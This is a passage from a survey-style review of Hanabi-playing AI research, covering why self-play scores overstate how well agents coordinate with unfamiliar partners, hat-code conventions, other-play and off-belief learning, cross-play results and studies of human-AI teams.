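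A program can score well with copies of itself but poorly with other partners for two reasons. First, many different policies have the same self-play score, and which one a program ends up with is largely a matter of chance. Second, a copy of a program only makes moves that the program's own policy prescribes, so the program's response to any other move has no effect on its self-play score. Two programs that differ only in how they react to unfamiliar moves will have the same self-play score, even if one discards its oldest card whenever it can for the rest of the game and the other tries to work out what its partner meant. Learning agents meet some unusual moves in training because they explore at random, but random moves don't follow another player's convention.

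### Why self-play works for chess

Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, and these programs also beat opponents they had not trained against. Dizdarević and colleagues contrast this with cooperative games, where agents trained through self-play can overfit to one way of playing.

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a pair of policies, one per player, where neither player can do better by changing only their own. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but Bard and colleagues point out that they are interchangeable. The players can take their policies from different equilibria, and neither gains or loses by it.

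The proof is short. Let u(a, b) be the first player's average payoff when the first player uses policy a and the second uses b. The second player gets −u(a, b) and so wants u to be low. Suppose that (a, b) and (a′, b′) are both equilibria. Then:

- u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b), because the first player can't gain by switching from a to a′
- u(a′, b) ≥ u(a′, b′), because the second player can't gain by switching from b′ to b
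- u(a′, b′) ≥ u(a, b′), because the first player can't gain by switching from a′ to a
- u(a, b′) ≥ u(a, b), because the second player can't gain by switching from b to b′

The chain ends where it began, so all four payoffs are equal.

*Strictly Competitive Games*, a textbook-style chapter on game theory, gives a different proof of the same result. It also shows that an equilibrium policy in such a game guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent. In one example, the first player chooses between two rows. The top row gives 4, 3 or 5 points, depending on the opponent's choice, and the bottom row gives 6, 2 or 1. The top row guarantees at least 3 points, and the opponent can prevent the first player from getting more. The first player can therefore choose the top row without knowing anything about the opponent.

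In Hanabi, both players receive the same payoff, so the second player also wants u to be high. This reverses the second and fourth inequalities, so the chain no longer holds. We can conclude only that neither u(a′, b) nor u(a, b′) is higher than u(a, b) or u(a′, b′). A team that takes one player from each equilibrium therefore never does better than either original team, and the argument doesn't rule out a score of zero.

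### A three-player game with one signal

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) tested this on a tiny game related to Hanabi. Either hand A or hand B is dealt, with equal probability. Only the first player sees the hand, and that player then sends one of two signals. The other two players each guess which hand it is. All three get 1 point if both guesses are right and nothing otherwise.

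The researchers trained 30 teams by self-play from different random starting points. Some teams learned that the first signal means A, and others that it means B. The researchers then measured each policy's "vulnerability", which is its self-play score, J(p, p), minus its lowest score, J(p, q), with any partner q from the other runs. The largest vulnerability was about 1, the whole payoff.

In this game, a convention that the players don't share is worse than no convention. Two guessers who ignored the signal and always said "A" would be right half the time and average 0.5, but they would be wrong every time if they trusted a signaller with the opposite convention.

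The interchangeability result covers only two-player games, but self-play can also work well in some games with more players. MacQueen and Wright note that programs based on self-play have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker. They explain this by showing that a game is safe for self-play if it is close to a set of separate two-player contests with stable equilibria. In a small three-player version of poker, their figures imply that a policy loses at most about 0.06 units of payoff when it meets opponents from other training runs. Hanabi players, unlike poker players, need the others at the table to understand them.

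### One hat code, 40,320 versions

The recommendation strategy for Hanabi depends on a code that the players must agree on beforehand. Naming a rank to the first, second, third or fourth player on the left stands for 0 to 3 ("play card 1" to "play card 4"). Naming a colour to one of those players stands for 4 to 7, in the same order ("discard card 1" to "discard card 4").

Suppose one listener has learned the code's table with the two rows swapped, so that colour hints stand for 0 to 3 and rank hints for 4 to 7. In the earlier example, the four listeners' hands have the numbers 0, 4, 0 and 2. The sum is 6, so the speaker gives a colour hint to the third player on the left, which this listener reads as 2.

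Each row below shows what would happen if that listener were the one with the swapped table:

| Listener | What the speaker meant | Sum of the three hands they see | 2 minus that sum (modulo 8) | What the listener decodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Play card 1 | 6 | 4 | Discard card 1 |
| 2nd | Discard card 1 | 2 | 0 | Play card 1 |
| 3rd | Play card 1 | 6 | 4 | Discard card 1 |
| 4th | Play card 3 | 4 | 6 | Discard card 3 |

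Every number is off by 4, which swaps "play" and "discard" for the same card. The strategy's priority list recommends a discard only if the hand has no playable card, so a listener who wrongly decodes "play" always has a card that was unplayable when the speaker gave the hint. In the example, the second listener would play a dead card, and the team would make a mistake. A listener who wrongly decodes "discard" has a card that the team could have played.

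The first listener might not discard the card immediately, because under the strategy's rules a player told to discard gives a hint instead if the team has a hint token. But this listener also uses the swapped table to give hints, so all four teammates would decode the wrong number. Two teammates without a playable card could each make a mistake before anyone gave a new hint, and a third mistake ends the game.

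Five players who all use the swapped table do not have this problem. With the same shuffled deck, they would play and discard the same cards in the same order as a team using the original table, and only their hints would differ. The same is true of any other way of matching the eight kinds of hint to the eight numbers, because a speaker can always give any of the eight kinds and the players ignore what the hints literally reveal. There are 8! = 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 ways to match them.

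All 40,320 codes therefore have the same self-play score, so nobody could tell from the score which code a team uses. If two groups each chose a code at random, their codes would match on an average of one of the eight kinds of hint, and in about 37% of cases they wouldn't match on any.

Players who use different tables can't easily fix the mismatch during the game, because they aren't allowed to discuss it and a hint that meant "I use the other table" would itself need an agreed meaning. A careful player might notice that a teammate keeps playing dead cards and guess the reason, but the strategy has no step for this. The rules fix what a hint literally reveals, so that part means the same thing to everyone. Strangers could start from this literal meaning, but the recommendation strategy doesn't use it.

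### The same problem in learned agents

Learned agents also disagree about what hints mean. Bard and colleagues compared ACHA agents that had similar scores but came from separate training runs. One used colour hints to tell its partner that their fourth card could probably be discarded. Another used different colours to indicate which card the partner could play. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls such arbitrary conventions "handshakes" and describes them as common in the best self-play policies.

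Agents trained separately can still learn similar conventions. The Rainbow agents that Bard and colleagues examined all settled on similar strategies, mainly using rank hints to signal that the newest card was playable. The researchers suspect that this is partly because Rainbow remembers only the last action, which greatly limits the strategies it can learn. But the self-play score doesn't measure this similarity, and the Rainbow agents scored lower than ACHA in self-play.

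Programmers could try to avoid handshakes by agreeing on a better training method. Hu and colleagues proposed one called other-play, which uses the fact that Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable. Let φ be a way of relabelling the colours, and let φ(p) be policy p with its colours relabelled. If p uses "red" to mean "play your newest card", φ(p) might use "blue" for this. Then:

- J(φ(p), φ(p)) = J(p, p), because the colours all work the same way in the game
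- J(p, φ(p)) may be much lower, because the players read each other's hints differently

Other-play trains a policy p to maximise the average of J(p, φ(p)), the expected score when p plays with a copy of itself relabelled by φ. The average covers all relabellings, and the five colours can be relabelled in 5! = 120 ways. A policy that gives "red" a special meaning does badly on this average because the relabelled copy usually gives that meaning to a different colour, so the method discourages such conventions.

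The recommendation strategy depends on whether a hint names a colour or a rank, but not on which colour, and it breaks ties by card position. Relabelling the colours therefore doesn't affect it, so all 40,320 versions of the hat code would score the same in other-play as in self-play, even though they are still incompatible with each other.

In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show that other-play has this weakness in general. Several incompatible policies can tie for the best other-play score, and the method has no consistent way to choose between them. They add a tie-breaking rule and prove that the result is optimal for a formal version of the problem. But they conclude that the formal version doesn't reflect the aims of zero-shot coordination, because researchers wanted to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

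### When no possible hand is left

A stranger can also make a move that a program cannot interpret. Some programs, such as SPARTA, work out their own hand from their partner's moves. They assume the partner follows a particular policy and rule out every hand for which that policy would have chosen a different move. If the policy would not have chosen the partner's actual move for any hand, no possible hands remain.

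SmartBot tracks what is publicly known about every hand, and its inferences rely on its partners following the same policy. With a different partner, according to Bard and colleagues, those inferences can rule out every possible identity for one of its cards. In an early experiment, the researchers paired SmartBot with ACHA agents, and every game ended with SmartBot crashing because ACHA made moves that nobody should ever make under SmartBot's assumptions. When they tried simple fixes, the teams scored zero.

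The paper doesn't describe the fixes, but a standard one shows why preventing the crash isn't enough. Suppose the program allows for a small chance that its partner moves at random. A move that the assumed policy never makes is then equally unlikely for every hand, so the program doesn't change the probabilities it assigns to the hands. It can continue, but it learns only what the move literally reveals.

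Unlike a crash, a mismatch in the hat code gives no warning, because every kind of hint stands for some number and every number for some instruction. A listener with the swapped table can decode every hint and may notice the problem only when a card turns out to be unplayable. The code is efficient because it uses all its signals, but that leaves none that could reveal an error.

### Human teams agree beforehand too

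Strong human teams also rely on prior agreement, so it may seem unfair to hold it against programs. Bard and colleagues suggest that the human equivalent of self-play is the performance of an established team. The H-Group divides its conventions into levels, and its *learning path* says that newer players should tell the others their level before a game starts. Its *Intro & Warning* explains that the group sometimes changes its conventions and lists the changes in a dedicated channel on its chat server. Jean-Baptiste's *Convention of Strasbourg // Convention de Strasbourg* reports that a group from Strasbourg wrote down its own rules after hundreds of games together.

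Agreement appears to help people a great deal. vEnhance (2023), in *The depth of Hanabi*, describes playing in person and then online with only a few rough shared ideas, such as that a hint means "play all". The website tracked what each player knew about their own cards, but the group still rarely got a perfect score. After learning the H-Group's conventions, vEnhance found that even the basic ones led to a perfect score more often than not in the standard game, if the players made few mistakes. This is one player's recollection, and practice presumably helped too.

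The bot developer's post *Hanabi* reports that some people consider it cheating to agree on conventions in advance, though they accept conventions that emerge naturally during play. The developer disagrees, and finds the game difficult and dependent on luck without conventions. Even players who use conventions tend to frown on hat codes, which they consider too strong.

Human players also achieve high scores through prior agreement, but their conventions cover less than a program's policy does. A policy determines every move, while human conventions leave many situations to the players' judgement. Bard and colleagues point out that even beginners hint at playable cards in their first game, and that they play cards they have only partly identified because they trust the intention behind the hint. H-Group members use only basic strategies with newcomers. According to vEnhance, the group wants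 its conventions to be intuitive and easy to remember, and experienced players break them when the situation demands it.

People can also misunderstand each other when their conventions differ. One example is the bluff, a hint that gets a teammate to play an unhinted card by making them think it is part of a finesse. Board Game Arena's *Post changes in the Hanabi forum before editing*, a discussion page for the site's Hanabi guide, notes that the H-Group doesn't allow bluffs on a player who isn't next in turn, while players on the site do. An H-Group member playing on the site might mistake such a bluff for a real finesse and draw false conclusions about the other cards.

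### Learning a code and guessing one

People who learn the recommendation strategy have to copy the table in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display*, which is itself a form of prior agreement. The strategy's score therefore depends on prior agreement even if it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to machines. A published table increases the number of possible partners. Everyone who learned the code from that article would use the same one of the 40,320 versions, so strangers among them could play together at once. The self-play score would then be a fair prediction of how they would score together if they made no arithmetic errors, but not of how they would score with a partner who hadn't read the article.

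Players can follow some conventions without agreeing on them first. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* gives the example of two friends who have agreed to meet at San Francisco's City Hall but not where in the building. Both would probably go to the main entrance. Similarly, many Hanabi players would guess that a hint about one specific card means "play this now", but nobody could guess that naming a colour to the third player on the left stands for 6.

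Hu and colleagues explain that such guesses depend on labels that both people understand because they share a background. An agent that starts from a random policy and learns only from its own games has no such background. It treats a colour hint and a rank hint as just two actions, and may give either one any meaning that works with its copy.

### What self-play tests and what it leaves out

Working with partners who share a plan is a real skill, and many useful teams work that way. Lerer and colleagues' search method starts from a convention and then looks for the best move, assuming that partners will follow the convention. The researchers argue that people typically do the same.

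Comparing teams that rely on similar agreements helps show how much skill a self-play score reflects. The information strategy uses the same eight kinds of hint and the same sum as the recommendation strategy, but averages 1.68 points more because each hint conveys more useful information and the rules for acting on it are better. When one SmartBot player uses search and the other keeps following the same policy, the team's average rises by 1.22 points. The searching player plans ahead and draws correct conclusions about hidden cards because it knows its partner's policy. An agreement alone would not produce either improvement, so a high self-play score is evidence of efficient communication, planning and inference.

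A high self-play score doesn't show that a program can recognise an unfamiliar convention or adapt to it, because its copy never uses one. Caution about a partner's conventions can even lower the score. A listener that allowed for a swapped table would have to doubt every instruction to play a card, and would sometimes hold back a card that its copy had correctly told it to play. Training for the highest J(p, p) therefore discourages the kind of doubt that would be useful with a stranger.

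Self-play also gives a program no reason to make its hints easy to understand. vEnhance describes a "clarity principle" among advanced players, under which an otherwise excellent hint may not be worth giving if it is too confusing, because a teammate who misreads it can ruin the game. A program that plays with its own copy doesn't face this risk, so it can always choose an efficient hint over a plainer one.

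## Scores when the partner is another program

Bard and colleagues measured how far scores fall when separately trained programs play together. For two-player games, they took the best Rainbow agent and the ten best of 50 independently trained ACHA agents. Each of the 11 played 1,000 games with a copy of itself and 1,000 with each of the others.

The agents averaged 20 points or more when paired with copies of themselves. They scored far less when paired with each other, and some got essentially zero with every partner except their own copy. The standard errors were below 0.09 points, so chance can't explain the drop. Scores fell in the same way in four-player games, where one agent joined three copies of another.

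The misunderstandings come from clashing conventions. For example, one ACHA agent used colour hints to signal discards, while another used them to signal plays. In the first agent's games with itself, the partner responded to a colour hint by discarding its fourth card in 37% to 45% of cases, depending on the colour. If the second agent hints a colour to get a card played, the first may discard its fourth card instead. If the first hints a colour to get a card discarded, the second may try to play a card and fail.

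Some of the drop comes from scoring lost games as zero, though Bard and colleagues give no figure for this effect. A pair that averages close to zero must have lost nearly every game. If it typically played five to ten cards correctly before its third mistake, counting those cards would raise its average to between 5 and 10 points, which would remove a quarter to a half of the drop from a self-play score of 20.

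### Other-play: shuffling the colours in training

Other-play trains a policy with relabelled copies of itself to discourage conventions that depend on particular colours. The program randomly relabels the five colours for each player at the start of each training game, so one player's network may receive a card as red while the other's receives it as blue.

Hu and colleagues trained Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) agents with and without other-play, and with and without a side task in which the network predicts whether each card is playable, discardable or unknown. For each of the four combinations, they trained 12 agents, using four network designs and three random starting points per design. Each pair of agents played 10,000 games.

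| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with side task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play lowered the self-play score by 0.03 to 0.04 points, which is within the margin of error, and raised plain SAD's cross-play score by almost 13 points. Hu and Foerster had introduced the side task to improve self-play, but it alone raised plain SAD's cross-play score by 15 points. Hu and colleagues think the side task encourages agents to act on what hints literally reveal.

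In one pairing of agents trained with SAD but without other-play, one agent named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play shuffles the colours during training, which eliminates conventions tied to a particular colour, but an agent can still give all five colours the same arbitrary meaning. One agent trained with other-play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and it was the worst partner for the best agent in its group. Agents with the simplest network design cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while more complex designs led to more varied strategies and lower scores.

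Later researchers applied the same idea in other ways. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) builds the 120 colour relabellings into the agent's network, or applies them to a trained agent. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) looks for a wider class of relabellings, those that preserve the average score of the best self-play policies. Applying 11 of these after training improved cross-play in every group of agents tested.

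### Off-belief learning: starting from the literal meaning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, tried to prevent arbitrary conventions altogether. They illustrate the method with a small game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

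Agents trained by self-play use the light and score 10. When agents from different runs play together, they score 10 if they agree on what the light means and −10 if they don't, for an average of about zero. Agents trained by off-belief learning instead remove the barrier, a signal that needs no prior agreement, and score 5 both with themselves and with each other.

In self-play training, an agent interprets its partner's past moves by the same policy that it is still learning. This circularity lets arbitrary conventions take hold, because a signal is useful as soon as both copies treat it as meaningful. Off-belief learning separates the two policies. The agent interprets past moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, and assumes that everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. In simplified notation, the value of action a is:

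- Q(a) = Σₕ B₀(h) · [r(h, a) + V₁(h, a)]

B₀(h) is the probability that the player holds hand h if all earlier moves came from π₀. r(h, a) is the number of points action a scores immediately, and V₁(h, a) is the average number of points still to come if everyone follows π₁.

At level 1, π₀ is a player who moves at random. A random player has no reason to choose one hint over another, so "green" means only that the card is green. The agent can still learn to give helpful hints, because it expects its partner to use literal information well. At each higher level, the policy from the level below replaces π₀. A level 2 agent can therefore infer that a hinted card is probably useful, since a level 1 player tends to hint at useful cards.

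Hu and colleagues prove that each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy apart from training errors. They tested this in two-player Hanabi, scoring lost games as zero. They also paired their agents with two programs that none of the agents had trained with. Rank Bot, trained with other-play, hints a card's rank to signal that its partner should play it, while Color Bot hints the card's colour. According to Cui and colleagues, the colour convention is hard to obtain naturally, so the researchers at first gave Color Bot an extra 0.25 points for each colour hint.

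| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
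| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

The SAD agents are the 12 from the other-play experiment, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the rest. K-level reasoning also starts from a random player, but trains each new agent to play well with the previous one, which is kept fixed.

Level 1 scores 20.92 in self-play, about three points less than other-play. The difference is roughly what a team loses by doing without conventions, and 20.92 is a useful estimate of what a two-player team can score with literal hints. Level 1 agents knew both the colour and rank of over 60% of the cards they played. By level 4 the self-play score is 24.10, within the margin of error of other-play's 24.14, and the cross-play score is two points higher than other-play's. With three players the cross-play gap is wider, at 23.02 points against 17.36.

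Other-play's high score with Rank Bot is misleading, because Rank Bot is one of the five other-play agents in the test. Other-play agents averaged only 4.05 with Color Bot, which communicates differently.

### Mixed teams of hand-written programs

Hand-written programs can be easier to combine if their hints mean only what they literally reveal. Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents*, tested 11 programs: five simple lists of rules, five search programs and one that moved at random. One of the rule lists, IGGI, plays a card that is certain to fit. If it has none, it hints at a useful card, and if it can't do that, it discards a useless card or its oldest one. Each program played in teams of two to five, where its teammates were all copies of one partner program. There were seven such partners and 11,200 games in total. Points scored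 before a loss still counted.

The best program, Piers, averaged 11.18 points, and IGGI averaged 10.96. These scores are low partly because the seven partners included one that moved at random and one with deliberate flaws. The flawed partner gave random hints and played cards with as little as a 25% chance of fitting. No program averaged more than 4.82 points with it.

The team also tested whether it helps to know the partner's policy. A search program that considered every move its partners might make averaged 5.90 points. Its average rose to 10.74 when the researchers gave it a copy of each partner's program so that it could predict their moves. This version scored highest of all 11 programs in games with three, four and five players, and with the flawed partner it beat the next best program by about a point and a half. But a program playing with an unfamiliar partner wouldn't have a copy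 of that partner's program. Walton-Rivers and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest that a future version learn about its partners by watching them.

The test excluded hat-code players because their moves depend on the hands they can see, including the search program's. To predict those moves, the search program would have to know its own cards, which Hanabi players can't see.

The 2018 competition in Maastricht had a "mirror" track, in which programs played with copies of themselves, and a "mixed" track, in which they played with other partners. James Goodman's search program won both. According to Bard and colleagues, the program by Canaan and colleagues came second in the mirror track. It followed a sequence of rules chosen by an evolutionary algorithm and averaged 17.52 points, about three fewer than Goodman's.

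In the mixed track, Goodman's program adapted during play. It used Bayes' rule to estimate which of several known policies its partners were following, then used those policies in its simulations. This works if the partner's policy is one of the known ones or close to one. Bard and colleagues doubt that the result is a good guide to play with other partners, especially those not built from published rules or from the competition's own code. The track also had only five programs, two of which were samples.

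### Testing against forty partners

Dizdarević and colleagues call the choice of test partners a central issue in evaluating ad hoc play. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, used 40 partners from four self-play methods, including SAD with and without the side task. None of these methods was designed for play with strangers. The two-player averages were:

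| Method | With other runs of the same method | With the 40 outside partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| TrajeDi | 15.95 | 14.13 |
| MEP | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |

The last three methods train a main agent with a group of partners and encourage those partners to behave differently from one another. ScaPT, which Hui and colleagues introduced, lets the partners share most of one network, so a large group needs less memory. With outside partners, ScaPT scored only 0.31 points higher than MEP, and both scores have standard errors of about 3, so the test doesn't establish which is better.

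Training with more partners raised ScaPT's scores only up to a point. In five-player games with the outside partners, it averaged 6.18 points after training with a group of two, 11.35 after training with five, 11.39 with eight and 9.10 with 15. All four averages are less than half the maximum score.

Off-belief learning scored highest with other runs of the same method and lowest with outside partners. Hui and colleagues conclude that it lacks genuine zero-shot coordination ability. That seems too strong, because its level 4 agents averaged 21.78 points with Color Bot, which they had not trained with. The 40 outside partners came from ordinary self-play and probably used many arbitrary conventions, which an agent can't work out from the literal meaning of hints. The three group-based methods had trained with partners that learned by a similar kind of Q-learning, which may have given them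 an advantage. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that their 40 partners can't represent every possible unfamiliar partner and that the results may be biased.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) makes the related criticism that group-based training gives agents little ability to adapt to partners they did not train with. Its benchmark uses the cooking game OvercookedV2 and tests new partners and new kitchen layouts separately, because an agent may fail with either.

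*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) extends this kind of test to language models. Its version of Hanabi has only three colours and three ranks, for a maximum of 9 points, so its scores aren't comparable with the others here.

### Agreement without adaptation

A high cross-play score between runs of one method may mean only that every run learned the same policy. Separate runs of Rainbow, for example, were nearly identical, so Bard and colleagues used only one Rainbow agent in their pairing experiment. In their response tables for two Rainbow agents, a hint about 1s, 2s or 3s led the partner to play its newest card 47% to 52% of the time for one agent and 48% to 54% for the other.

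Two Rainbow agents would probably score well together, even though Rainbow remembers only the last action and so cannot learn about a partner during a game. Hand-written programs are the extreme case of similar partners, since separately downloaded copies of WTFWThat are identical. Off-belief learning is designed to make separate training runs converge on the same strategy, which partly explains its high cross-play score.

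Agents can also score well together without sharing all their conventions, if they rarely use the ones that conflict. Hu and colleagues trained two groups of four agents separately, with the members of each group learning together. Agents averaged about 23.5 points with partners from their own group and 20 with partners from the other. The two groups used colour hints in very different ways, but both gave them so rarely that the mismatch lowered scores only a little.

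Cross-play averages also depend heavily on which agents are in the test. Removing one of the 12 agents trained with SAD and other-play raised the group's average by three points. In the same paper, an older self-play agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, while the 12 retrained SAD agents averaged 2.52 with one another. The researchers had picked the older agent for its cross-play score, so it wasn't typical.

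Differences in network design among the retrained agents can't explain the whole gap. Only 24 of the 132 pairings in that group matched agents with the same design. Even if all the other pairings had scored zero, those 24 could have averaged at most 13.9 points.

### Does self-play rank predict cross-play rank?

Among strong agents, self-play rank is a poor predictor of cross-play rank. The four versions of SAD in the other-play experiment differ by at most 0.16 points in self-play but by almost 20 in cross-play. Of the seven agents in the off-belief learning comparison, SAD ranks third in self-play and last in cross-play. Level 1 of off-belief learning scores three points less than SAD in self-play and over 18 points more in cross-play.

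A low self-play score is more informative than a high one. In both experiments, no method's cross-play score was more than 0.2 points above its self-play score, so an agent that plays badly with itself is unlikely to do well with other runs of its method. The two scores can also rise together when researchers improve a single method, as with off-belief learning, where each level scored higher than the last on both.

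Cross-play within a method predicted performance with outsiders better. In the test by Hui and colleagues, five of the six methods come in the same order whether their partners are other runs of the same method or the 40 outside agents. The sixth method, off-belief learning, falls from first place with its own runs to last with the outside agents.

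## Scores when the partner is human or imitates humans

Hu and colleagues also tested their agents with people who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played two games in random order, one with an agent trained by ordinary self-play and one with an agent trained by other-play, the method that shuffles the colours in training. Both kinds of agent average about 24 points with copies of themselves. With people, the self-play agent averaged 9.15. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, gives the other-play agent's average as 15.8 and describes the players as members of a board game club.

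The self-play agent was a favourable choice because Hu and colleagues had picked it for its cross-play scores. Their own SAD agents cooperated poorly even with one another and might have done worse with people.

Hand-written agents had already reached similar scores with people. *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (Eger, Martens and Alfaro Cordoba, 2017) compared three. Outer plays cards that are known to be safe and gives informative hints. Intentional chooses an action for the person to take and gives a hint that should prompt it. Full does the same, and also treats the person's hints as signals to play or discard. According to Hu and colleagues, the approach averaged around 15 points with people.

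*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) reports that the public record of these games covers 228 people and 2,040 games, with the agent drawn at random for each game. But two players made 53% of all the human plays, and the median player played only two games.

In 2021, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory held a contest in which 21 people each played two games with each of seven agents. The agents had anonymous labels and kept no memory between games. They included FireFlower, Rainbow and an off-belief learning agent, all of which do well in self-play. Cyclone, Kantack's own agent, won with an average of 16.5 points. The off-belief learning agent scored about four points less.

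| Agent | Self-play average | Average with people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | About 24 | 9.15 |
| Other-play agent | About 24 | 15.8 |
| Off-belief learning | 20.9–24.1, depending on level | About 12.5 |
| Cyclone | 20.1 | 16.5 |

The first two agents played with one group of people and the last two with another, so only comparisons within each pair are fair. The first pair had nearly the same self-play score but differed by more than six points with people. In the second pair, the agent with the lower self-play score did better with people. The contest was small, with each agent playing two games with each of 21 people, or 42 games in total, although Kantack reports at least 49 for the agents in the comparison.

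### Which partners people preferred

Other studies asked people what they thought of their partners. Liang and colleagues (2019) compared an agent that chooses hints by what a listener would infer from them with a baseline that uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Neither was a near-perfect self-play program. Fukushima and colleagues report that 41% of people paired with the agent that modeled the listener thought it was human, compared with 24% for the baseline. If the 246 completed surveys were split about evenly between the agents, the difference is nearly three times its standard error.

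A good score doesn't guarantee that people like an agent. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Pena and colleagues, 2021) compared learned and rule-based partners on both score and how much people liked them. According to Fukushima and colleagues, people preferred the rule-based partner, although scores were similar.

A larger experiment found that people can also prefer learned partners. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. Agents based on off-belief learning got some of the highest teamwork ratings, above those of rule-based agents. Such agents can average about 24 points in self-play, so a high self-play score doesn't make an agent unpopular. The results also went against an earlier assumption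 that people would prefer the agents that score highest when paired with agents trained by other methods.

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play two games with the rule-based agent Piers, two with a version of Rainbow and, for comparison, two with another person. After each pair of games, the students rated from 1 to 6 how cooperative their partner had seemed and how much they had worked as a team.

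| Partner | Cooperativity | Teamwork |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Piers | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Rainbow | 2.4 | 3.3 |

Piers scored close to a human partner on both scales, and the difference in teamwork could have been chance. Rainbow scored far lower on both. The teamwork score understates Rainbow's gap because it includes the students' ratings of their own contribution, which stayed between 4.5 and 4.7 whoever the partner was.

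Before giving their ratings, the students learned whether they had played with a person or a program. This may have favoured the human partners, but it can't explain the difference between the two programs. Attig and colleagues expected Rainbow to do badly because its strategies would be harder for people to interpret. But this version had learned by playing with Piers, so the study doesn't show how people rate an agent trained in self-play.

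### Measuring what people read into hints

Fukushima and colleagues propose a way to measure how much hints convey beyond their literal content. Before each play, they calculate the probability that the card will fail to fit, using only what the hints literally reveal and which cards the player can see. They then compare this with what happened:

- convention gap = average calculated failure probability − share of plays that actually failed

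In one example, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or blue 4 can be played. After subtracting the cards in view, eight possible cards remain, including one red 2 and two blue 4s, so the literal failure probability is 5/8. If people play such cards and fail much less often than that, they are relying on more than the literal hints.

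The team proves that the gap averages out to zero over many games under three conditions:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices reveal nothing about the hidden cards beyond their literal content.
- The player uses only what they have seen in the game.

The second condition holds if the partner picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or rank, but it fails if the partner prefers to hint at playable cards, even if the two players haven't agreed on anything. A positive gap therefore doesn't prove that the players share a convention.

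The gap was 26.2 percentage points in 425 games between people on the website hanab.live, and 46 points for cards that no hint had pointed at. When people passed over the card that was safest by literal information, that card would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the cards they chose failed 5.3% of the time.

Fukushima and colleagues also applied the measure to the games from Eger and colleagues' study. People took similar risks with all three agents, playing cards with average literal failure probabilities of 38% to 41%. But 34.4% of their plays failed with Outer, compared with 14.4% with the more successful of the two agents that reason about intent. The gap between the literal failure probability and the actual failure rate was therefore 24.1 points with that agent and 6.2 with Outer. Evidently, people looked for intended meanings in every partner's hints, but Outer's choice of hints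 conveyed less.

In games between rule-based agents, the gap was −0.6 points, mostly because those agents usually play only cards that are certain to fit. Some programs do use conventions, however. When five levels of off-belief learning agents played among themselves, the gap rose from 1.6 points at the lowest level to 21.7 at the highest, which is close to the human figure. A team using the recommendation strategy would presumably have a very large gap because its hints are in code, but a person who hadn't learned the code couldn't use them. The measure is therefore more useful when one player is a person, as Fukushima and colleagues recommend.

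### Training on human play

Cyclone won the Johns Hopkins contest after training with an imitation of a single person. The agent scores each possible move on 12 weighted factors, such as the chance of playing a card that fits or of discarding one the team can spare. Kantack recorded 376 of his own decisions and adjusted the weights until the agent matched 64.2% of them. He then trained a second version to score well with this imitation and entered that second version in the contest.

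For comparison, he trained a third version in self-play. It averaged 20.6 points with a copy of itself, slightly more than the contest version's 20.1. The contest version learned different weights from its human-like partner. When a hint singles out one card, the self-play version gives a weight of 5 to playing it, while the contest version gives it only 1.5. People are more likely to single out a card that isn't playable, so a person's hint is weaker evidence that the card should be played. The contest version also discards more readily, which Kantack thinks leaves fewer discards to its less reliable partner.

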